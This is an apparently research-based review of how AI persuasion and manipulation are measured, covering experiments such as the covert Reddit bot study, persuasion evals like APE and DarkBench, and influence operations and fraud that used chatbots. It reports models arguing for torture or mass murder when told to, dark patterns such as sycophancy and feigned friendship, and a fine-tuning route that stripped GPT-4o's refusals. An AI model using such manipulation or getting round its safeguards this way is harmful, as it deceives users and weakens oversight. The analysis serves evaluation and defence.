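The researchers conclude that findings from one place may not hold in another. That warning is sensible, but these tests don't establish it for manipulation, because the researchers pooled all participants in each country, including those who only read cards. Participants in India may have been more willing to donate or sign something after any message. They also considered different policies, such as replacing farm subsidies with cash, while British participants considered tax on private school fees. To find out whether Gemini has more influence in India, researchers would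 need to measure how much more it influenced people than the cards did in each country, then compare those differences.

### Could a study like this show that manipulation is absent?

Suppose Google DeepMind repeated the policy study with a new model and found no manipulative replies from the goal-only version. With about 1,200 people and at least five replies each, it would have checked about 6,000 replies. When an event never occurs in n trials, the upper limit on its rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n, which here is one reply in 2,000. A chatbot that sent a million such replies a day could therefore still send 500 manipulative ones. The limit would apply only to the eight tactics, these instructions and manipulation the judge can detect.

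A null result for efficacy would be harder to interpret. The cards are persuasive too, so a model that did no better than the cards could still be influencing people by manipulative means. Every group was shown something, so it is unclear how many card readers would have changed their answers just because they were asked twice. A positive result is just as ambiguous, since efficacy also counts honest persuasion. The study has no human persuader for comparison, so it can't show whether Gemini would give a fraudster anything that a competent salesperson would not.

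So a study of this kind could not show that a model never manipulates anyone, but it could refute a narrower claim, such as "these tactics flip at least 5 percentage points more people than the same facts without them". Researchers would need two models matched on facts and length, and about 4,800 people in each group to estimate the difference to within 2 points. That is about nine times as many as in the comparison of flipped policy beliefs.

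Even then, the experiments would test manipulation without its consequences. The funds, food supplements and campaign groups were all invented, and participants in the finance studies appeared to risk at most 50p. In the policy studies, participants could not leave the browser window to check whether an organisation existed. King, describing the work for Google DeepMind, warns that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere, and writes that the company is still exploring how to ethically test higher-stakes subjects, such as deeply held personal beliefs.

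This could bias the results in either direction. People have no prior knowledge of an invented fund and nobody to ask about it, which should make them easier to sway. But a real fraudster can choose lonely or frightened victims and manipulate them for weeks. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship, romance and vulnerable groups among the things they did not test.

### When opinions and actions come apart

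In the finance studies, talking to a model made people far more likely to change their plan but only somewhat more likely to commit the bonus to it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) examined this gap directly, using real petitions.

The two experiments involved 14,779 British adults, who each talked for about seven minutes. Some discussed a neutral topic, while others talked with a model that tried to get them to sign a petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. The model had instructions not to reveal this aim. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and pressed the button to submit it.

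The persuasive chats raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave the organisation about 8p more of their bonus. The chats had a small effect on a tedious clicking task that earned money for the organisation, but it was no longer significant when one popular petition about child poverty was excluded. When people could redirect the money they had raised to another charity, the chats made them 11.3 points more likely to leave it with the organisation.

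The researchers then tested whether the versions that changed opinions most also collected the most signatures. The first experiment had 15 versions, made from five models and three kinds of instruction, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05 (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one). The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, and the correlation was 0.18. Neither correlation was distinguishable from zero.

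These correlations compare versions of a chatbot, not individual people, so they don't show that a person's opinion is unrelated to what that person does. They also rest on very few data points. With eight strategies, a correlation of 0.18 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so the data don't rule out a fairly strong link.

The results for particular strategies are more convincing. Telling the model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions in both experiments, as in the earlier work on policy. But in the second experiment it was the worst of the eight at getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act added 21.2 points, and leading them through increasingly firm commitments added 20.6. A model that could mix all the strategies did best, adding 23.7. How much people said they had learned from a conversation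 closely tracked how far each version of the model changed opinions, but had no detectable relation to signing.

One explanation is that the two effects occur in different people. In further analyses, opinions moved mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among those who already did. Supporters need little convincing, but many have not acted, and a short push may be enough. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the difference between persuading voters and getting supporters to vote.

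If they are right, the experiments on opinions miss what a model can do to people who already agree with it, which matters for a campaign trying to turn quiet sympathisers into activists. The experiments' rankings of methods may also not apply to behaviour. For example, the finding that personalisation adds little comes from opinion ratings, and nobody has shown that it holds for signatures or money. When the team later tested Claude against professional canvassers, they had it describe what a donation achieves instead of arguing the issue.

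Some of the eight strategies come close to the tactics that Akbulut and colleagues count as manipulative. One had the model dwell on how people would feel if they failed to act, which resembles a guilt trip, and another used vivid images to provoke moral outrage. A third, making a plan, is harmless by comparison and worked about as well as the others. All eight strategies fell within 7.5 points of each other, so the choice of strategy again mattered less than getting someone into the conversation at all. There is little evidence so far that a model needs manipulation to get people to take these small actions. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and getting people to hand over their savings might take more pressure.

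### The Reddit experiment

Everyone in these studies had agreed to take part in research and knew that they were talking to a computer, or at least that the conversation was part of a study. A team at the University of Zurich tried to find out what happens when people have not agreed to take part and do not know that they are talking to a computer or are in a study.

The researchers chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. The forum had 3.8 million users, according to *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025). AI wrote 1,783 comments there over four months, The Decoder reports, and heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* says 13 accounts were used. The accounts had invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives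 Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Vice's *AI chatbots secretly ran a mind control experiment on Reddit* reports that a separate bot scanned users' profiles to help tailor the replies.

The team claimed that AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than humans, according to the headline of PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. The figure deserves little weight. It comes from a preliminary write-up that the team never published. The human commenters had to draw examples from their own lives, while the software could invent a victim or an expert to suit each thread, so much of its advantage may have come from lying about who was speaking. The forum's users award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view, but a delta is a public gesture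 made on the spot and doesn't show whether the change lasted.

The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers and told the forum on 26 April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments but defended the study. They wrote that telling people would have made the study impossible, that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that they had read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful.

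A university ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It also argued that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, because the insights were important and the risks minimal. Reddit's chief lawyer said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university then announced that the researchers had voluntarily decided not to publish, as Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports. The team withdrew the study amid public anger and a legal threat, not because anyone had shown the results to be wrong.

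Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers did not follow recommendations the ethics committee had made before the study. The committee now plans stricter reviews and wants researchers to coordinate with online communities.

### What researchers may do to people who have not agreed

The university's view that the risks were minimal is plausible if the only risk is distress to individual readers, each of whom saw a comment or two among many, but critics were concerned about a different harm. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. The study could do this damage even if no comment changed anyone's mind. The damage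 is close to process harm, and ethics reviewers who look only for trauma will miss it.

The objection to the Zurich experiment is that it combined false identities with a lack of consent, in a place whose users had a rule against this. Neither explains the objection on its own. Akbulut and colleagues also deceived people, with a fake investment platform and campaign groups that didn't exist, but their participants had signed up for a study, stood to lose only pennies, and learned the truth before they left. Experiments on campaign mail also reach voters who never agreed to be studied, but those voters receive a real campaign's message, of a kind they would get anyway.

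Researchers could have studied the forum in other ways. The moderators pointed out that they regularly help researchers who ask first, and that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts without experimenting on anyone. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, by Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, condemns the Zurich study but defends experiments done openly. For example, a community could vote to allow some AI accounts over the next six months and learn afterwards which accounts they were.

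Members who had voted on such an experiment would be on their guard, so it would probably understate what a hidden persuader can do. An archive of old posts avoids that problem but can't show whether a new argument would have changed the poster's mind. Researchers can field-test an AI persuader that discloses what it is, as they test canvassers. They can test a manipulative one only on people who have agreed to take part and only for small stakes, limits that people running covert campaigns and frauds don't have to observe.

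## Automated tests with no human target

Those limits don't apply when the target is another computer program. Researchers can have one model try to talk a second model into joining a terrorist group without harming a volunteer. These tests are also cheap and quick. Inspect Evals' *APE*, a page in a public collection of AI tests, reports that in March 2026 three models each completed 600 topics in about 20 minutes, for about $16 in total. At that price, a developer can rerun a test on every new version of a model.

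Automated tests measure whether a model agrees to persuade someone towards a harmful end, how often it uses manipulative patterns, and whether it can sway another model that plays a person.

### Whether a model agrees to persuade

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, built the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) to measure whether a model is willing to try to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes the eval's 600 statements, 100 in each of six groups: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, statements that undermine human control of AI, and clearly harmful acts such as torture and mass murder.

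For each statement, the researchers instruct the tested model to persuade a user that the statement is right. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts with a belief in the statement between 0 and 20 out of 100 and opens by objecting to it. The conversation runs for three rounds. After each of the tested model's replies, one model checks for a refusal and another judges whether the reply was an attempt to persuade. The main result is the share of *first* replies that were attempts to persuade.

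In the 2025 tests, GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 clearly harmful statements. When the researchers asked it for direct help with the same acts, it refused every time. Its safety training had apparently taught it to refuse to help someone commit a crime, but not to refuse to argue for committing one. The researchers also retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's customisation service, using a method that gets past the company's checks on training data. Its refusal rate had ranged from 9% to 39%, depending on the type of harm, and fell to 2% or less after the retraining.

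FAR.AI told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about the results, and reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that the companies' next models made far fewer attempts to persuade. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that the improvement did not last at Google.

| Model | Attempts on clearly harmful statements |
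|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | about 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | about 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | close to 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | close to 0% |

One melodramatic sentence in the instruction told the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. With that sentence and a mention of research removed, Gemini 3 Pro still tried to persuade on 75% of the statements. Changing the reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through before it answers, made a much bigger difference for Gemini but none for the other two models. The results for GPT-5.1 and Claude show that developers can train this behaviour almost entirely out of a capable model. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and these scores may not apply to them.

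*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersuSafety, which also records what a model does after it agrees to an unethical task. The 472 tasks include running a financial scam and spreading misinformation. The tested model and a simulated target talk for up to 15 turns, and human annotators note whether the model refused. If the model went ahead, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores the conversation for each of 15 unethical strategies, from 0 (absent) to 2 (clearly present).

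Of the eight models tested, all from 2024 or earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often, but it used unethical strategies heavily on the tasks it accepted. The models' strategy scores aren't fully comparable, because each covers only the tasks that model accepted, and Claude was also the judge. Still, the results are a good reason to report refusals and tactics separately.

The same study included 100 ethically neutral tasks, where a model has nothing to refuse. When the researchers told Claude about the target's emotional weak points, its score for manipulative emotional appeals on these tasks rose from 1.29 to 1.77. A test that counted only refusals would not have detected this increase.

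### How often a model uses manipulative patterns

A dark pattern is a design trick that steers users against their own intentions, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. In *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to chatbots. They wrote example prompts meant to provoke each of six dark patterns, used language models to produce more, and reviewed the results, ending up with 660 prompts. Fourteen models answered each prompt once, and three of them (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) also judged every answer, including their own.

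| Pattern | What counts | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing a text's meaning while summarising or rephrasing it | 79% | 52–94% |
| User retention | Fostering a false sense of friendship | 77% | 41–97% |
| Harmful generation | Producing misinformation or criminal advice | 55% | 15–86% |
| Anthropomorphism | Suggesting that the chatbot is a person or has feelings | 35% | 1–76% |
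| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% | 1–64% |
| Sycophancy | Shading the truth to reinforce the user's views | 13% | 1–32% |

The researchers wrote the prompts to bring these patterns out, so the overall average of 48% doesn't measure how often ordinary chatbot replies are manipulative. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are now mostly of historical interest. The differences between patterns are more useful. Mistral 7B, for example, had the lowest rate of brand bias and the highest rate of sycophancy, so a single score for "manipulativeness" would describe it badly.

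*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) found the same problem on a larger scale. The study tested six leading models on 13,590 scenarios in six settings, from negotiations to tasks that a model carries out on its own, and ranked the models by how often they manipulated in each setting. The average correlation between rankings was 0.055, so a model's rank in one setting was almost no help in predicting its rank in another.

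The causes also differed. Instructions about honesty and the strength of the incentive mattered most when models had a reason to misrepresent what they would do later, whereas the difficulty of the task mattered most when they had a reason to misrepresent a fact. A developer who tests only one setting could therefore miss the conditions under which its model misleads people.

### Whether a model can sway another model

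OpenAI used to report three persuasion tests when it released models. In MakeMeSay, one model tried to get another to say a secret codeword without the second model noticing the aim. In MakeMePay, one model played a con artist asking another for money. ChangeMyView compared models' replies to posts from the Reddit forum of the same name with replies written by people. Human raters judged how persuasive the replies were, so this test was only partly automated.

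*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted the two games and seven other published tests and ran all nine on the same 15 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. An older model, GPT-4.1 mini, played the target whenever a test needed one. In its version of MakeMePay, the target has $100 and the score is the average amount the target gives away across 250 conversations. In MakeMeSay, the tested model has 15 rounds to win each of 50 games. It loses if it says the codeword first or if the target can name the word afterwards.

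Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every game of MakeMePay, so it ranked near the bottom in both. But it was among the top two models on four of the five tests of rational persuasion. Its low scores on the two con games don't measure how well it would play if it were willing.

Some models decline less openly. In another of the tests, the model had to write a paragraph of misleading evidence for a false answer to a factual question, and the target then answered the question. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but 64% of its paragraphs corrected the false answer. When it argued as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model.

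Willingness and ability multiply. If w is the share of attempts in which a model argues as asked, and a is its success rate in those attempts, its score is about

score = w × a

For GPT-5.6 Sol this gives at most 0.36 × 0.91, or about 33%, assuming that a correction never plants the false answer. A model of median ability that always complied would score 63%, so the less able persuader would appear nearly twice as dangerous. That ranking is correct for the two models as released, but it could reverse if someone removed GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, as FAR.AI did with GPT-4o. OpenAI avoided this confusion by running its games on versions of its models from before and after safety training.

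The average rank correlation between the eight tests that gave stable results was only 0.25. Leaving out refusals raised it to 0.34. It was 0.00 among the five models that the researchers class as frontier models, the kind that safety frameworks mainly cover. The rational persuasion tests correlated better with each other, but most of them also correlated with general ability. One had a correlation of 0.90 with a combined score for knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, so researchers could learn little about persuasion from it that they couldn't have learned from an ordinary benchmark.

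### Persuasion in developers' safety reports

Developers now cover persuasion unevenly in their reports. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Mythos 5.1 includes election tests and the simulated influence campaign that the company called inconclusive. OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework, so it no longer has a persuasion threshold to report against.

Google's safety report for Gemini 3 Pro covers both propensity and efficacy. According to Kowal and colleagues, Google found that the model used manipulative methods more often than its predecessors, but found no evidence that it had become more effective. They note that the odds of a change in belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, and although the error bars were too wide to rule out chance, they think a real increase is the most likely explanation. They are right that a study this imprecise can't show that efficacy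 stayed the same, but it can't rule that out either, so the sensible response is a larger study.

### Simulated people and model judges

A simulated target can make a model look more manipulative than it is with people. Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial conversations about public policy alongside their real ones, and Gemini used manipulative tactics more often in the artificial ones, whether or not it was told to use them. They think this is because simulated participants behave differently from real ones.

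The results also depend on the simulated person. When Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-4o as the user in APE, GPT-4o's refusal rate on clearly harmful statements fell from 28% to 19%. In one of the tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted, the target accepted almost every request until they told it to resist. In another test, models argued for eating less meat to two simulated personalities, one easy to persuade and one hard. The models' rankings with the two personalities had a correlation of −0.30, so models that did better with one tended to do worse with the other.

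Researchers have also compared simulated people with the real people they are meant to represent. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), none of the tested models could reproduce participants' initial opinions. When the models weren't given those opinions, the changes of opinion they simulated differed significantly from the human ones. Supplying the real opinions removed the detectable bias for some models but not others, and it requires the human data that automated tests are meant to do without.

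Model judges are easier to check, because researchers can have people label the same replies. For APE, three researchers labelled a sample of messages that excluded obvious refusals, and the judge's labels matched the majority's 84% of the time. On clearly harmful statements, where errors matter most, agreement was 77%. The judge could usually distinguish persuasion attempts from non-attempts, but it did no better than chance when Kowal and colleagues had it rate the strength of an attempt on a 100-point scale, so they used only yes-or-no labels.

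A judge's mistakes matter most when the true rate is low. Suppose a judge catches a share s of manipulative replies and wrongly flags a share f of innocent ones. If the true rate is r, the measured rate is

m = s × r + f × (1 − r)

When 1% of replies are manipulative (r = 1%), a judge that catches 90% of them (s = 90%) and wrongly flags 5% of the rest (f = 5%) gives a measured rate of 5.9%. Most of the replies it flags are not manipulative. If the developer eliminated manipulation, the measured rate would fall only to 5%. Judge errors of this size can't explain the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 on APE, but they could easily explain a gap between two models that scored 5% and 6%.

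Judge models may also favour models from the same company. In DarkBench, the Gemini judge found less brand bias in Gemini models than the GPT and Claude judges did. Using judges from several companies reveals such differences but doesn't show which judge is right, so someone still has to compare their verdicts with human ones.

### When two requests call for the same text

Even a perfect judge of refusals would leave a problem that is specific to persuasion. Consider two requests:

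- A teacher writes: "For a class debate, write 150 words in the voice of a night-shift nurse who opposes the congestion charge because no bus runs when she finishes work."
- A campaigner writes: "I'm posting on a residents' forum under a false name. Write 150 words in the voice of a night-shift nurse who opposes the congestion charge because no bus runs when she finishes work."

The same 150 words would serve both the teacher and the campaigner. A model that helps the teacher and refuses the campaigner gets a perfect score on this pair, but the campaigner can get the text by deleting a sentence from the request and asking again. A model that helps both fails the test, although it gives the campaigner only what the first model would provide on the second try. A model that refuses both makes the text harder for the campaigner to get, but it also refuses an ordinary classroom exercise.

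Refusal rates are more informative when hardly anyone has a good reason to want the text. Few people need a sincere appeal urging a particular person to commit torture, so a model can refuse all such requests without turning away many legitimate users, and rewording the request doesn't make the text acceptable. Inspect Evals' published results for three models from 2025 show how much the meaning of an attempt to persuade depends on the subject.

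| Attempts in the first reply | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful acts | 10% | 3% | 0% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 98% | 93% | 20% |
| Conspiracy theories | 100% | 79% | 13% |
| Controversial issues | 99% | 96% | 61% |

GPT-4.1's 10% on clearly harmful acts is a failure of its safeguards, but its 99% on controversial issues is not clearly one, because people often have legitimate reasons to ask for one-sided arguments on such issues.

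### Claims a low score can refute

A low score is evidence against claims about what a model tends to do. For example, FAR.AI told GPT-5.1 to argue for 100 statements supporting clearly harmful acts, and it almost never did. The claim that it will usually argue for such acts when told to is therefore false for requests of this kind. If the model had made no attempts at all, the usual formula would put the upper limit on the true rate at about 3%. That limit assumes a random sample of harmful requests, but FAR.AI generated its statements with software and checked them by hand. A cleverly disguised request might succeed much more often.

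High scores can also disprove claims. For example, if a model writes even one sincere argument for mass murder, its safeguards don't always prevent such arguments, whether or not the argument would convince anyone.

No score on these tests can refute the claim that "GPT-5.1 could persuade people to commit violence", because the model never tries to persuade a real person. Researchers can't ethically settle that claim with volunteers either. They could, however, test whether simulated results predict human ones on harmless subjects. For example, they could run a dozen models through both a simulated test and a human experiment on the congestion charge, then compare the rankings. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) points out that most manipulation benchmarks have never been checked in this way against changes in real people's beliefs. If the rankings matched, a low simulated score would be some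 evidence about a model's effect on people, at least on subjects like those in the experiment.

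## Observed use in influence campaigns, elections and fraud

Covert campaigners and fraudsters already use language models on real people. Records of some of this use come from accounts that developers ban, campaigns that platforms and researchers expose, and losses that victims report. These records show how people use models outside experiments. They are much weaker evidence of how many people changed their minds, because nobody can observe what the same audience would have believed otherwise.

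### Campaigns that developers have exposed

OpenAI and Anthropic can see what users ask their models to write, and both publish threat reports about accounts they have banned. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported on more than 40 networks, including hackers, scammers and influence operations. It found that these groups mostly added AI to their existing methods instead of inventing new ones.

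Anthropic (2025) described a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 bot accounts on X and Facebook, apparently for clients in several countries. The operator gave each account a persona with its own political leanings and used Claude to decide whether the account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. The bots engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, though that engagement could be as slight as a like from a stranger, which a person may hardly notice. According to The Hacker News (2025), the operation promoted moderate political views and aimed to last rather than go viral.

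In August 2026, OpenAI exposed a more elaborate campaign. Its report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators in Russia promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts and ranked countries on a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The listed experts also included at least three people with ties to the Council on Foreign Relations, none of whom had heard of the institute.

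The operators used ChatGPT to write posts and replies promoting the site and to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels, but not to write the site's articles. They instructed it to hide any sign that a Russian had written the posts and replies. Most of the posts got few views, while the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* disclosed two more operations, which had a wider reach. The company did not say how many ChatGPT accounts the operations had used.

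OpenAI gave the name Dark Clark to a Russian influence campaign that used ChatGPT. Its operators ran a fake think tank in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The operators also claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event had taken place, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

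The Iranian operation, Bogus Bylines, invented seven journalists. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, and to write the emails offering them to editors. Around a dozen outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of these articles between July 2025 and October 2026, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

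### What the Breakout Scale grades

OpenAI grades such campaigns on a scale that Ben Nimmo devised before he joined the company as an investigator. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) measures how far a campaign's material travels. Nimmo chose this measure so that investigators could apply it without knowing the campaign's aims, using only evidence that others could check.

| Category | How far the material travels | Example from OpenAI's reports |
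|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | "Tech and Tariffs", a set of social media posts |
| 2 | Several communities or several platforms, but not both | Bogus Bylines' comments |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Burke Institute, at the lower end |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Bogus Bylines' articles |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people | Dark Clark |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None |

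The scale is useful for comparing results within a case like Bogus Bylines, where the same operators used the same model to write articles and batches of social media comments. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports that the comments got little engagement, while the articles reached two categories higher because editors published them. This fits a remark by Nimmo, which Michigan Public (2024) reported two years earlier, that AI helps operators produce and translate material but doesn't help with their main difficulty, getting it in front of people in a credible way.

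Even a high grade does not measure whether readers believed the material. One of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site, where anyone can sign up and publish without staff review. Middle East Monitor did publish at least 21 of the articles, but it is unknown how many people read them or what those readers thought before and afterwards.

Dark Clark's Category 5 grade means that politicians commented in public, not that the operation changed their views. A far-right Polish politician may well have disliked Bandera's admirers already. Brookings, which published the scale, presents it as a way to assess impact without measuring changes in the behaviour of the people targeted. That makes the scale practical for investigators, but they can't use it to establish whether a message changed anyone's mind.

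The scale can also give a low grade to an operation that works quietly. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it suits campaigns that try to go viral and is less useful for others, such as the bot service Anthropic reported, which aimed to build long relationships. A private conversation that sways one official would stay in Category 1. In the "Vague Focus" case, OpenAI put the public posts at the low end of Category 2 but had too little evidence to assess the operation's social engineering (attempts to trick particular people).

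### What the models added

To measure a model's contribution, investigators would need to know how the same operators would have done without it. In an NPR report carried by KJZZ, Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, thought that AI had contributed more to the Iranian campaign of October 2026 than to the Russian one. He thought the Russians had used AI to save themselves work. According to OpenAI, they used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and less often to produce fake material. In the Iranian campaign, in his view, AI produced articles authentic enough for real outlets to print, which a similar operation would have struggled to do a few years ago.

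His view of the Iranian case is the best evidence of operational uplift in these reports, though it is one expert's judgement and not a measurement. The uplift he describes is also more in fluent English than in persuasion, and a good translator could have done the same job at a higher price.

Refusals and bans had limited effect on determined operators. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a person linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The same person also asked it to edit status reports, and OpenAI inferred from them a large and sustained effort against critics of the Chinese government. A group called Stop News was trying to use OpenAI's models again a year after the company first wrote about it. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”*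 (2025), the group also tried to make videos with other companies' AI tools.

### Counting AI content in elections

Most studies of AI in elections count things like deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people), advertisements or advertising spending. After the 2024 elections, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 election deepfakes and found no intent to deceive in half of them. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during that year's major elections. These counts are evidence against forecasts that AI fakes would be widespread. However, fact-checkers see only part of what circulates, and a few fakes could still matter if many undecided voters saw them.

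AI-made content was far more common by the American midterms of November 2026. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-made ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026). The project said the $137 million figure was "almost certainly" too low because AI use is hard to detect. After the election, it raised its estimate to at least $187 million, more than 90% of it in support of Republicans.

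These sums measure how much campaigns spent on ads that used AI, not what AI added. Without AI, the campaigns would probably have spent much of the money on ordinary ads, so the right comparison is between an AI-made ad and the ad that would have run in its place. The count also includes very different kinds of ads. Many were cartoonish videos, such as a clip of a politician hiding in a Trojan horse, and what researchers have learned from conversations with language models may not apply to them.

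Other researchers tested what models will produce. The Brennan Center, a policy institute in New York, tried popular chatbots between February and August 2026 and again in October. Ahmed (2026) writes in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but that most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. These tests provide evidence about safeguards, but they did not study voters deciding how to vote.

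### Estimating an effect on votes

KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) bases its headline on the opinions of analysts and campaign strategists. One of them thought the ads failed because they were often absurd, and a Texas voter remembered seeing some that were obviously fake but couldn't recall what they said. The analysts and strategists may be right, but this evidence doesn't include a comparison between people who saw the ads and similar people who did not.

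Election results can't show whether the ads worked. Many of the Republicans they supported lost, but might have lost by more without them. In Texas, Ken Paxton won the Republican primary for the Senate after an AI-made ad showed his opponent dancing with a Democrat, then lost the general election despite further AI-made ads. Judging the ads by these results would mean concluding that they worked in the primary but had stopped working by November.

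Surveys of public concern also provide little evidence of how many voters were fooled. About 61% of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms, according to a poll that KPBS cites, but this figure reflects people's worry about other voters being fooled.

There appears to be no published estimate of how many votes AI changed in the 2026 midterms. Researchers could not estimate this from the voter experiments without knowing how many voters had such chats and how long the effects lasted, and they have only limited evidence on this for 2026. The Standard cites a survey by a foundation for political consultants in which one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race, and two in five had already received election information from an AI search summary. Only 1% called AI their most credible source.

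Run for Something, a left-wing group, launched a tool that tracks language models' answers about candidates and recommends ways to change them. A conservative centre has studied which sources the models cite. If campaigns can change these answers, they could reach voters who ask a model an ordinary question, without using advertisements that can be counted or fake accounts that platforms can remove.

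### Fraud, where the harm has a price

Fraud avoids the dispute over whether a changed belief is harmful, because the harm is the money that the victim lost.

Fraudsters use chatbots. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, includes cases of romance scams and other fraud, and Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) lists fake legal services among them. As with propaganda, criminals have added chatbots to tactics they already used.

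In 2024, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent 101 volunteers different kinds of phishing email, which tries to get the reader to click a dangerous link. About 12% clicked on ordinary mass phishing emails. The rate was 54% both for emails that human experts had tailored to the recipient and for emails that AI had researched and written without human help. With only about 25 people in each of four groups, the true gap between AI and the experts could be more than 20 percentage points in either direction. The difference from mass phishing is more certain, and it matters because criminals couldn't afford to have an expert study every recipient, but software can do it for a few cents. After a click, a criminal still needs several more steps to steal any money.

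In a romance scam, the criminal builds trust over weeks before asking for money. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gilad Gressel and colleagues had participants exchange messages for a week with human operators and with a language model, without knowing which was which. At the end, 46% complied with a request from the model and 18% with one from a human. The sample was small and the request was harmless, so the result doesn't show that people would have sent their savings. The experiment is still closer to a real scam than a 14-minute chat about policy, and the model did better at building trust, which takes criminals the most labour. The researchers also interviewed 145 people with inside knowledge of scam organisations and concluded that these organisations already use models widely.

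The FBI's complaint centre counted $16.6 billion in reported losses to internet crime in 2024, a third more than in 2023. The US Federal Trade Commission counted $12.5 billion in reported fraud losses, up by a quarter. The number of reports to the commission hardly changed, but the share of people reporting fraud who said they had lost money rose from 27% to 38%.

The figures can't show that AI caused the increase, although it came as chatbots were spreading. Victims usually can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote the messages they received, so a complaint form can't reliably record it. Many victims never complain, and a change in who reports could alter the totals without crime changing. Cryptocurrency and fast payments have also made it easier to take money and harder to get it back.

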